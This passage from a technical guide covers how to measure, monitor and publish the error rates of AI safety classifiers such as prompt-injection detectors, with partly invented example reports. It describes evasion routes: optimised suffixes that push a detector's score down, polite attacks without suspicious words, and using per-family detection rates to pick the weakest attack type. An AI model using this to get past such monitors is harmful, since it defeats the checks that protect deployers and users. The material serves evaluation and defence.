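| All requests scoring between 0.65 and 0.85 | 4,001 | 5 |
| Requests that only a second classifier flags | about 6,900 | up to 67 |

**Sampling by score** means reading more of the texts just below the threshold. Each of the 4,001 texts is about 15 times as likely to be an attack as a random unflagged request, but the other 75 missed attacks score below 0.65. Biswas's results suggest that reading further down may not help much, because the attacks his three classifiers missed had average scores of about 0.01 or lower. To estimate the total number of misses, the deployer also has to sample low-scoring texts and weight the results. If reviewers read one in 200 of these texts, each attack they find counts as 200, so a single attack can change the estimate a lot.

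**A second classifier** can find attacks that the first one scores near zero. Leong tested this with 49 prompts that a DeBERTa classifier scored as safe after an attacker added suffixes optimised to lower its score. The LLM gpt-4o-mini flagged 41 of them and 0.7% of 1,000 harmless prompts. At those rates, it would flag about 6,800 harmless requests in the example and 67 of the attacks that the first classifier missed.

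The figure of 67 is probably too optimistic. The suffixes targeted only DeBERTa, so there was no particular reason for gpt-4o-mini to fail on the same prompts. Ordinary attacks that DeBERTa misses may also be hard for gpt-4o-mini to detect, for example because they are polite requests with no suspicious words.

The same problem affects the popular shortcut of estimating the first classifier's detection rate from the attacks that the second one catches. Suppose the first classifier catches 920 of 1,000 attacks and the second catches 800, including 760 that the first also caught. The estimate is 760 ÷ 800 = 95%, but the true rate is 92%. The estimate is right only if the two classifiers' errors are independent, and it is too high if both tend to miss the same attacks.

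NeuralTrust uses an LLM judge to check its detectors' production verdicts and count the correct verdicts, false positives and false negatives. The company groups the errors into categories, writes new training examples for them and retrains the model. It says this cut one classifier's false-positive rate on short transactional messages from about 5% to zero without reducing detection. This is a reasonable way to find recurring mistakes, but the judge's own errors can inflate the count of false negatives. In the example, a judge that misclassified 0.1% of harmless requests as attacks would report about 976 misses in addition to the real ones. People would have to check the reported misses before using them to estimate a detection rate.

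With **planted test attacks**, the deployer doesn't have to search traffic for real ones. The deployer sends known attacks through the live system and counts how many are flagged. With 1,000 planted attacks and a detection rate of 92%, the sampling error is about 1.7 percentage points either way, if the attacks are not variants of a few templates. The test also reveals faults that a benchmark can't, such as software that cuts off the end of a long document before the classifier reads it. However, the result covers only the attack families planted. The deployer also has to mark planted attacks in the logs to keep them out of the calibration set and estimates of prevalence.

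**Incident reports** are the only source that identifies cases by the harm they caused rather than by their classifier score. They are a poor basis for estimating a rate because they include only harm that someone noticed and reported. A person who jailbreaks a chatbot will not report it, and the victim of an injection may never learn why an agent sent an email. Each report is still a useful test case, because the deployer can check what score the text received and plant variants of it to see whether the classifier misses those too.

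A deployer can combine these methods, using planted attacks to measure the detection rate for each attack family, a second classifier to find families missing from the test, and a small random sample to put an upper limit on how much both could have missed.

### Thresholds after a model update

A threshold can stop working even if users keep sending the same kind of text, because the language model under the safety classifier can change. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained linear probes on one version of a model and set the thresholds to flag 1% of harmless prompts. They then replaced the model with its successor and left the probes and thresholds unchanged.

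They made 18 comparisons across 16 updates of public models, in two phases:

| | Comparisons | False-positive rate at least doubled | Fell by half or more | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 9 | 8 | 0 | 1 |
| Phase 2 | 9 | 2 | 1 | 6 |

The false-positive rate rose most, from 1.01% to 15.12%, when Mistral-7B v0.1 was replaced by its instruction-tuned version. The detection rate also rose, from 39.6% to 79.1%, so someone who checked only the detection rate would have thought the probe had improved. The AUROC fell by 0.0058, the largest AUROC change in any comparison.

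The false-positive rate fell in only one update, from Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 to v0.2. It dropped to about a twentieth of its previous level, but detection also fell, from 73.8% to 36.5%. The AUROC barely changed, from 0.978 to 0.973. A deployer would have seen fewer complaints about false alarms while the classifier missed more than twice as many attacks.

AUROC barely reflects these changes because it depends only on the order of the scores. An update that adds the same amount to every score keeps that order but moves more texts across the threshold. If the scores follow a bell curve, a shift of 1.3 standard deviations would raise the false-positive rate from 1% to 15%. Real updates also changed the spread of the scores. Shire and Kim found that changes in the mean and spread together predicted the change in the false-positive rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 57 of 63 tests in Phase 2,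 including 17 of the 22 in which the rate changed substantially.

The counts do not measure how often an update will break a threshold. Shire and Kim chose the Phase 1 updates without a written rule, and all of them started from base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions. Phase 2 is closer to what most deployers face, since eight of its nine updates started from a model already trained to follow instructions. Two of those eight changed the false-positive rate by a factor of two or more, though one of the two also changed the default text around the user's prompt, which may have contributed. When Shire and Kim read the hidden states at a different position, three Phase 2 comparisons changed category.

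The overall false-positive rate can change little while the rate on hard benign texts changes much more. After the update from Phi-3-mini to Phi-3.5-mini, the overall rate was about 1.2 times as high, but the probe flagged 2.2 times as many of the safe XSTest prompts that contain alarming words. A deployer whose users ask about security should therefore keep a separate set of hard benign texts for checks after updates.

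Shire and Kim compared several checks that need no new labels. They used 156 comparisons from Phase 1, covering many layers of each model, and counted a threshold as damaged if its false-positive rate had at least doubled or halved:

| Check after the update | Damaged thresholds detected | Undamaged thresholds passed |
|---|---|---|
| Large drop in AUROC, or a low AUROC | 1.9% | 100% |
| False-positive rate estimated from the scores' mean and spread | 91.8% | 89.8% |
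| Flags counted on stored harmless prompts | 93.6% | 88.6% |
| Test for any difference between old and new scores | 96.6% | 54.3% |

Counting flags is the simplest of these methods and about as accurate as the estimate. The general test for differences has the highest detection rate, but it raises a false alarm for nearly half of the undamaged thresholds because scores can change without moving many texts across the threshold.

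To correct the threshold after a model update, Shire and Kim ran 1,000 stored harmless prompts through the updated model and set a new threshold at the same quantile. Averaged over many random splits of the data, the false-positive rate returned to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target in all nine Phase 1 comparisons. Resetting the threshold this way requires the deployer to keep the texts as well as their scores, because the old model's scores can't be used to set a threshold for the new one. The texts also have to resemble current traffic.

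Resetting the threshold does not always restore the old detection rate. In the comparison with the largest increase, detection was 39.6% before the update and 35.1% after the reset. In seven of the nine comparisons, detection stayed close to its earlier level or rose. A deployer should therefore run the planted attacks again after each reset.

These results come from probes on models with up to nine billion parameters. A classifier that reads only text doesn't change when the chatbot does, but its vendor can retrain it, and an LLM used as a judge can get a new version. NeuralTrust releases a retrained model only if it beats its predecessor on the company's benchmark, which doesn't guarantee that a customer's threshold will produce the same false-positive rate as before. A text classifier that screens replies also receives different texts once a new chatbot writes them. Rerunning the stored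 harmless texts before any of these changes is a precaution that takes little effort.

### Monitoring traffic for changes

Traffic also changes without any update, for instance when a service adds a language or a new group of customers. Leong tested a monitor that needs no labels. It compares a classifier's most recent 100 or 200 scores with a fixed set of earlier ones, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic. For every possible score, the monitor calculates the share of texts at or below it in each set, and the statistic is the largest gap between the two shares. The monitor raises an alarm when the gap exceeds a limit set on traffic without a shift.

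The test covered four classifiers and five kinds of shift in 800 runs. Each run had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 different texts, mostly harmful. The monitor eventually raised an alarm in every run, and Leong counted 694 of these alarms (86.8%) as valid detections. In the other runs, the monitor raised an alarm before the shift or also raised one on a matching stream without a shift. With the smaller window, valid alarms came about 40 texts after the shift on average.

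The monitor's main practical problem is false alarms. It raised a false alarm on 2.0% to 9.5% of streams of 500 harmless prompts, depending on the classifier. A million requests contain 2,000 stretches of that length, so the monitor would raise very roughly 40 to 190 false alarms. When Leong mixed harmless conversations, code, creative writing and other prompts, the false-alarm rate for the DeBERTa classifier rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Resetting the monitor's limit on a representative sample of the mixed traffic cut the rate to 2.6%, so the monitor itself needs local calibration.

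The monitor is also insensitive to small changes. In a simulation, about 20% of the traffic had to shift before the monitor raised an alarm in 80% of cases. If attacks rose from 0.1% of traffic to 1%, it would almost certainly not raise an alarm. Methods that add up small deviations over time detected a 4% shift after about 930 texts. But one of them raised false alarms on nearly all of the mixed harmless traffic in one run and on 6.6% in another. Leong did not resolve this conflict.

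An alarm means that the scores have changed, which can happen without the classifier becoming less accurate. In Leong's test, the change was mostly a sudden arrival of harmful prompts, which the classifier may have been scoring correctly. The monitor can also miss a shift that makes the classifier fail. When Leong used 22 prompts with suffixes that had caused DeBERTa to misclassify them, the monitor on DeBERTa's scores missed the shift in 38 of 40 runs, because most of these prompts received scores similar to those of harmless text.

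A plain count of flags is easier to interpret because it reflects the threshold the deployer uses. At a false-positive rate of 1% and 100,000 requests a day, a deployer can expect about 1,000 false alarms a day, and chance alone would rarely move the total by more than about 60. Normal variation is larger in practice because requests from the same user resemble each other. The deployer can measure that variation in the trial run.

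When the alert count rises, reviewers should read a random sample of the new alerts before anyone changes the threshold. If nearly all are harmless, the false-positive rate has probably gone up and the deployer should recalibrate. If many are attacks, prevalence has gone up, and the cost rule then favours a lower threshold.

Software that automatically keeps the flag rate constant would raise the threshold during a wave of attacks. Shire and Kim measured the effect by resetting the threshold after a model update to flag the same share of unlabelled traffic as before. When harmful prompts rose from 1% to 5% of that traffic at the same time as the update, detection fell from 37–42% to 21–23% in seven comparisons.

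## What to publish so that others can use the numbers

Before deployers can calibrate a threshold on their own traffic, they have to choose which classifiers to try, and that choice depends on what publishers report. Many report little. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) analysed about 32,000 model cards, the short documents that accompany released models. Of the completed evaluation sections, 37.8% described the test data and 26.9% gave results such as F1 scores. The cards cover many kinds of models, and those for safety classifiers may be better. But even Meta's card and OpenAI's tables, which are fairly detailed, omit the thresholds used to calculate their rates.

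### A report on an invented classifier

The following report is for Larch 2.1, an invented classifier that screens what an agent reads. Its results are also invented. The right-hand column gives the mistake each item prevents.

| Item | Entry for Larch 2.1 (invented) | Mistake it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Version and date | Release of 2 March 2026, test of 9 March 2026 | Applying the rates to a retrained model with the same name |
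| Input unit | One whole document or tool output. Larch splits texts of more than 512 tokens and flags the whole text if it flags any segment | Reading a rate per document as a rate per segment or per session |
| Label rule | An attack is any instruction in outside material that would redirect the agent, whether harmful or not | Expecting the same detection rate under another definition of attack |
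| Data sources | Harmless: logs from 12 customers' agents, public posts about security, public contracts. Attacks: new ones from a contractor, one per template | Assuming that the test texts resemble one's own traffic |
| Overlap with training data | No exact or near-duplicates. Some training texts came from the same website as the contracts | Mistaking familiarity with a source for skill at detection |
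| Choice of thresholds | Set on 20,000 other log texts for false-positive targets of 2%, 1% and 0.1%, before anyone scored the test texts | Treating a rate fitted to the test texts as evidence about other texts |
| Texts without a score | 14 timeouts, which the tables count as unflagged because Larch lets such texts pass | Assuming that the classifier judged every text |
| Tester | Larch's developer, without an outside check | Mistaking a seller's test for an independent one |

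The results come in two tables. The first has the harmless texts that Larch flagged, with 95% intervals in brackets:

| Threshold | Agent logs (10,000 texts) | Posts about security (1,000) | Contracts (300) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.31 | 212 = 2.1% (1.9–2.4%) | 184 = 18.4% (16.1–20.9%) | 33 = 11.0% (7.9–15.0%) |
| 0.62 | 97 = 1.0% (0.8–1.2%) | 121 = 12.1% (10.2–14.3%) | 12 = 4.0% (2.3–6.9%) |
| 0.94 | 11 = 0.1% (0.1–0.2%) | 46 = 4.6% (3.5–6.1%) | 0 = 0.0% (0.0–1.3%) |

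The second has the attacks that it flagged:

| Threshold | Explicit overrides (500 texts) | Fake tool results (400) | Polite requests (250) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.31 | 492 = 98.4% (96.9–99.2%) | 356 = 89.0% (85.6–91.7%) | 95 = 38.0% (32.2–44.2%) |
| 0.62 | 485 = 97.0% (95.1–98.2%) | 312 = 78.0% (73.7–81.8%) | 55 = 22.0% (17.3–27.5%) |
| 0.94 | 441 = 88.2% (85.1–90.7%) | 204 = 51.0% (46.1–55.9%) | 20 = 8.0% (5.2–12.0%) |

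Separate columns keep readers from relying on an average that doesn't match anyone's traffic. At a threshold of 0.62, Larch flags 2.0% of all harmless texts (230 of 11,300), but none of the three groups has a rate near 2.0%. It also flags 74% of all attacks (852 of 1,150), but deployers who mostly face polite requests would catch less than a third as many attacks as they would expect from that average.

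The counts matter most in the cell with no false alarms. Without the 300 beside it, a reader could take 0.0% to mean that Larch is safe to run on contracts at a threshold of 0.94. The interval shows that the true rate could be above 1%. These intervals use Wilson's method, which still works when a count is zero.

The tables leave out precision and F1 because a deployer can calculate both from the counts and its own prevalence. A publisher could add the AUROC in a footnote, but it should not replace a row.

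A publisher also has to say which sources of variation an interval covers. *PIDS-Bench* reports that DeBERTa flagged 31.4% of security-related prompts, with an interval of 28.8% to 34.2% that accounts for the choice of test texts. The standard deviation between training runs was 5.3 points, so retraining the model could easily move the rate outside that interval. A customer who receives regular updates needs both the interval and the standard deviation between runs.

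### What goes wrong without the header

Readers can misinterpret a correct table if the header omits where the texts came from. Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, demonstrated this with detectors of malicious Android apps. They combined harmless apps from Google's store first with malware from Chinese app stores, then with malware from Google's store. When the malware came from Google's store instead, the detection rate of the detector Drebin fell from 96.4% to 84.6%. Its accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 98.0%, since most of the apps were harmless. The address of Google's store was one of the five strongest signs of a harmless app, so the detector had partly learned to tell the stores apart. A reader could have suspected this from a report that named the source of each class.

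If the publisher doesn't explain how it chose the threshold, others can't repeat the test. The developers of MTK, the jailbreak detector discussed earlier, describe calibrating it on part of a validation set, but their released code lacks the procedure for setting the threshold. Tehabsim and colleagues therefore had to approximate the threshold with their own split of the ToxicChat data. Their paper does name the exact version of the code they tested.

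Test sets can also overlap with each other. *PIDS-Bench* has 43,172 test and training entries but only 40,479 different prompts, because two of its special test sets reuse texts from the main one. One of these, which balances the attack types, takes 2,288 of its 2,297 texts from the main set. Shire and Kim publish these counts, so readers can see that good results on both this set and the main one are hardly better evidence than a good result on one.

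### A one-page minimum

The header and the two tables for Larch fit on one page. If a publisher can't supply all of it, some parts are more valuable than others:

1. The threshold, the version and the input unit, with the number of texts tested and flagged, for attacks and for at least one group of realistic harmless texts.
2. Separate counts for each attack family.
3. The label rule, the overlap with training data and the way the publisher chose the thresholds.
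4. Counts for further groups of harmless texts, especially hard benign ones.
5. Intervals.

Intervals come last only because readers can calculate them from the counts. Attack families rank above further harmless groups because a deployer can measure its own false-positive rate in a trial run, as the previous section described. Measuring a detection rate takes far more work, and few customers could collect thousands of attacks themselves, as some publishers have. If a deployer can't run a trial, for example because the vendor offers no test access, the false-positive rate on a similar population is the most important number to publish.

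A buyer can use the same list to judge a report. When an item is missing and the seller can't supply it, the buyer should assume whatever is least favourable to the tool. A false-positive rate given without a unit probably applies to a single segment. If the publisher doesn't address overlap with the training data, the test texts may resemble that data, so it is better to treat the detection rate as an upper estimate. If the publisher doesn't say how it chose the threshold, the buyer should assume it tuned the threshold on the test texts.

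### Scores for every text

The most useful addition to that page is a file with the score of every test text. For Larch, it would have one line for each segment of 12,450 texts. These are four (invented) lines:

| Text | Group | Attack | Segment | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00417 | Agent logs | no | 1 of 1 | 0.0031942 |
| 11048 | Contracts | no | 3 of 9 | 0.5719006 |
| 11316 | Explicit overrides | yes | 1 of 2 | 0.9998127 |
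| 12207 | Polite requests | yes | 1 of 1 | 0.0467715 |

With this file, a deployer can use thresholds other than the three in the tables. To evaluate Larch at a false-positive rate of 0.5% on agent logs, the deployer sorts the 10,000 scores for those texts and takes the 50th highest as the threshold. It then counts the attacks in each family that score at or above the threshold and weights the families by the attack mix it expects. Choosing the threshold on the test texts has little effect on the result here because there are 10,000 of them.

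The file also lets a deployer see problems that a three-row table can hide, such as tied scores or a cluster of attacks just below the threshold like MTK's. The scores need all their decimals for this, because rounding to three would turn Prompt Guard 1's threshold of 0.99988, and many of the scores around it, into 1.000.

To let others check the labels or run a competing tool on the same texts, the publisher has to release the texts as well as the scores, in a form that it can't later change without others noticing. *PIDS-Bench* does this by freezing its data. Shire and Kim publish a SHA-256 checksum for every file, which is a short code calculated from the file's contents. Changing one character produces a different code, so anyone can verify that they have the original test files and that nobody has since removed the awkward cases. A checksum cannot show that the labels are right or that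 a classifier has never trained on the texts. Shire and Kim also list the exact versions of the software they used, which removes another possible reason for different results.

Goehausen and Sousa compute a hash of the programs that load their 16 datasets, so that a repeated run uses identical texts, but they treat their own product as a black box. This is a reasonable compromise for a company that doesn't want to reveal how its detector works, because customers can still check the results if they can submit texts and see the scores. Publishing each text's score would make this easier.

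### What existing guidelines require

Medicine has had reporting rules for diagnostic tests since 2003, and these tests make the same two kinds of error as safety classifiers. *STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015) lists 30 items that every study of a diagnostic test should report. It stresses that sensitivity (the detection rate) and specificity (100% minus the false-positive rate) depend on the patients and are not fixed properties of the test.

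Several of the items carry over directly. Researchers have to report the cut-off for a positive result and whether they fixed it beforehand or explored several. *PRIDASE 2024 guidelines for reporting diagnostic accuracy studies in endodontics*, which adapts such rules to dentistry, has the same requirement. *STARD 2015* also requires confidence intervals and a table of test results against true conditions, which gives the same counts as the Larch tables. Studies should report how severe the disease was in patients who had it and which other conditions the remaining patients had. For a safety classifier, the counterparts are the attack families and the hard benign texts. Another item covers indeterminate results, such as Larch's 14 timeouts.

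*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) is the best-known proposal in machine learning. It introduced the model card, a document of one or two pages. A card should state the decision thresholds and the reasons for them, and a digital card would ideally have a slider showing the results at other thresholds. Every card should also break the results down by group, with intervals where possible, and include test data that outsiders can obtain. If the training data is proprietary, the developer should at least describe its broad composition.

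"Model Cards for Model Reporting" includes two sample cards. The card for a smile detector gives all its error rates at a threshold of 0.5 and explains why. The card for a toxic-comment classifier falls short of the paper's own advice on thresholds. It reports only a variant of AUROC, which a website's moderators could not have used to set a threshold. But it does illustrate why cards need version numbers. The classifier's first version did badly on comments with words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and the fifth did much better, so a card for either version would mislead users of the other.

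| | On thresholds | On test data |
|---|---|---|
| *Model Cards for Model Reporting* | State them and give reasons, ideally with a slider | Use public sets with typical and difficult cases |
| *STARD 2015* | State them and say whether they were fixed beforehand | Say where, when and how the study found its participants |
| *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* | Set them on separate validation data | Separate test data early, and add recent data to well-known sets |
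| *PIDS-Bench* (its own practice) | Choose them on validation data and keep them for every test set | Freeze the files and publish checksums |

Arp and colleagues also say that testers should not remove texts with uncertain labels from the test data, because a deployed classifier has to judge such texts too. They recommend relating false positives to how common harmless cases are, so that readers can see the resulting workload, and showing ROC curves only up to practical false-positive rates.

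But good guidelines don't guarantee good reports. Arp and colleagues looked for ten common mistakes in 30 machine-learning papers from the four leading security conferences and found at least three in every paper. The papers discussed only 22% of the mistakes found. Some papers did not describe their parameter tuning at all, so the reviewers could not tell whether the researchers had tuned on the test data. In a survey of the papers' authors, 62% of respondents agreed that tuning on the test data is easy to avoid. The survey received 49 responses from 135 authors, and those who responded may have been more interested in the subject than the rest.

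Medicine has had more time to improve its reporting, with modest results. Bossuyt and colleagues report that the first version of their list, from 2003, was followed by an average gain of only 1.4 items per study. *Adherence to the Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic Accuracy (STARD) 2015 Guidelines* found that 74 ultrasound studies reported an average of 19.7 of the 30 items. The table of counts seems to be omitted especially often. According to *Has the STARD statement improved the quality of reporting*, fewer than 20% of 114 articles in a radiology journal included one, although it is probably the item readers need most for their own calculations.

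A longer list might not help. Sounderajah, Guni and Liu (2025), in *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*, add or modify 18 items for tests that use AI. *Mapping and Quality Appraisal of Artificial Intelligence Preferential Reporting Checklists*, a review of such lists, identifies the resulting length as a possible barrier to use. This is a good reason to keep the minimum report to one page. Software can enforce part of that minimum. For example, Mozilla.ai's registry checks its entries against a fixed format, according to *Benchmarks & Model Cards*.

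Some of the new items are still worth borrowing. *AUDIT-AI*, a planned study of detectors of AI-written text, has published its completed STARD-AI checklist. It covers who labelled the data, whether the data reflect the population the test is intended for, who has a commercial interest in the product, and whether the researchers stored its outputs so that others can audit them. It also has an item on how the product was developed. According to the checklist, the detectors' vendors don't disclose this, so the researchers note each detector's version. Outside testers of safety classifiers will often have to do the same.

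### What EU law requires

Two EU laws require figures on accuracy or error (Article 15 in both), but neither requires sellers of safety classifiers to publish a table like Larch's.

Article 15 of the Digital Services Act (2022) requires online intermediaries, such as social networks and hosting services, to publish a report on their content moderation at least once a year. If they moderate with automated tools, the report must include "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of those tools. This duty applies to the platform that uses a classifier, not the company that sells it. Small companies are exempt unless they run a very large platform. Very large platforms must also break the accuracy figures down by official EU language (Article 42), which would reveal whether a classifier works well only in English.

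Article 15 doesn't specify a metric, test set or threshold. The European Commission may prescribe templates for the reports and did so in 2024, but a common layout doesn't make two figures comparable if the platforms measured them on different data. Suppose a platform's classifier removes 10,000 posts, 500 users appeal and 300 of them win. The platform could call this an error rate of 3%, but it is the share of removals that users successfully contested, not a false-positive rate or a miss rate. The true share of wrongful removals is probably higher because many users never appeal.

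The AI Act (2024) has a narrower scope but requires more detail. Article 15 covers high-risk AI systems, such as those that select job applicants or assess creditworthiness. Once these rules apply, providers must declare a system's accuracy, and the metrics used, in its instructions for use. The instructions are written for deployers, and Article 15 itself does not require providers to publish them. The article also doesn't prescribe a metric, but it requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods.

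A prompt-injection detector is probably not a high-risk system by itself. It may be part of one, such as an agent that screens job applications, but the accuracy declared for that system could cover how well the agent ranks applicants and omit the detector's error rates. A buyer who wants the rates in the Larch report will usually have to ask for them in the contract.

### Test sets that everyone can train on

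The best argument against releasing test texts is that developers will train on them, either deliberately or because the texts end up in web data. Arp and colleagues point out that methods can become fitted to a dataset even without training on it. Researchers who keep developing methods on a well-known dataset gradually select the ones that suit it. Either effect could have contributed to Qwen3Guard's poor results on Young's new attacks.

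If the test texts are private, however, outsiders can't check the results. Shire and Kim make this criticism of two ready-made injection detectors, ProtectAI v2 and DeBERTa-PI, whose model cards report results on proprietary test sets that are neither frozen nor independently verifiable. Developers can get some of the benefits of both private and public test sets in three ways.

A **private test set with a public sample** lets readers judge what the texts and labels are like while most of the set stays secret. If the publisher split the texts at random and a classifier does much better on the public part than on the private part, it has probably been trained on the public texts. Testing a classifier that runs on the vendor's servers gives the vendor every private text. To keep those texts private, the tester needs a copy of the classifier that runs locally or a contract that forbids the vendor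 from keeping them. Otherwise, the tester needs a new test set for the next round.

With **delayed release**, the publisher keeps the texts secret but publishes their checksum with the results. When it releases the texts a year later, anyone can confirm that they are the ones it used. The publisher can't swap the texts afterwards, but it could still prepare ten test sets, publish ten checksums and release only the set with the best results. It should therefore say in advance which checksum belongs to which result, and readers should be suspicious of checksums whose texts never appear.

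An **outside evaluator** can hold the texts and run all the tools. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that a model card is only as reliable as the people who write it. They doubt that standards will prevent misleading cards any time soon, and recommend third-party audits as a complement. Independent results are still uninformative if the threshold is hidden or the harmless texts are unsuitable, so an outside evaluator also needs to publish the items in Larch's header, including who paid for the test.

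### Attackers, privacy and licences

Vendors may also worry that attackers will read the report. Attackers gain little from the threshold. If they can download the classifier, they can calculate every score without the report, and if they can't see scores, knowing that the threshold is 0.62 doesn't help them get below it. The detection rates for each attack family are more useful to them. An attacker who reads Larch's second table will try polite requests first and, at a threshold of 0.62, will need about 1.3 attempts on average to get past the classifier, compared with about 2.9 for one who picks among the three families at random for each attempt.

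That advantage is small, but it grows with the number of families. If Larch caught 97% of attacks in 49 families and 22% in one, an attacker choosing families at random would need about 22 tries on average to get a prompt past it, and the table would again reduce that to 1.3. The difference matters if the deployer suspends accounts after a few flags, but it matters less if attackers can test prompts on an account of their own, because they will then find the weak family without the table.

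Despite such worries, deployers need the family rates so they can add other protection where the classifier is weak. This is a stronger argument for publishing than Kerckhoffs's principle, which security researchers often cite and which says that a system should stay secure even if the attacker knows how it works. Arp and colleagues invoke the principle when they recommend testing a system against attackers who know its internals and adapt to it. But it was made for ciphers, where a secret key still protects the message when everything else is public. A safety classifier has no such key, and every classifier discussed here misses some attacks. A sensible compromise is to publish the rates but withhold the texts and scores of missed attacks until an update catches them, since anyone could copy those texts. A vendor who finds a severe weakness could tell its customers first and publish the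 rate after the fix.

Production texts can contain names, passwords and business secrets, so privacy is a good reason not to publish them, but it is a much weaker reason to withhold counts. Anthropic released the flag rate from its shadow deployment without releasing any conversations. A publisher can often release scores too, each with only a broad category such as "agent logs", but should avoid categories so specific that they identify a customer. Readers can't check the labels of texts they can't see, so it helps a lot to have an outside evaluator inspect a sample under a confidentiality agreement.

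Dataset licences and product terms can block the publication of test results. Some datasets forbid commercial use, which may rule out a vendor's benchmark. Mozilla.ai keeps a table of licences for its registry and requires a legal check for non-commercial datasets. A product's terms can also forbid customers from publishing test results without the vendor's consent. Database companies have used such terms, known as DeWitt clauses, for decades. A buyer should look for one before testing a classifier and try to have it removed, or at least get permission to share the results with other customers. If the vendor refuses, the buyer can still run the test for its own use, unless the contract forbids that too.
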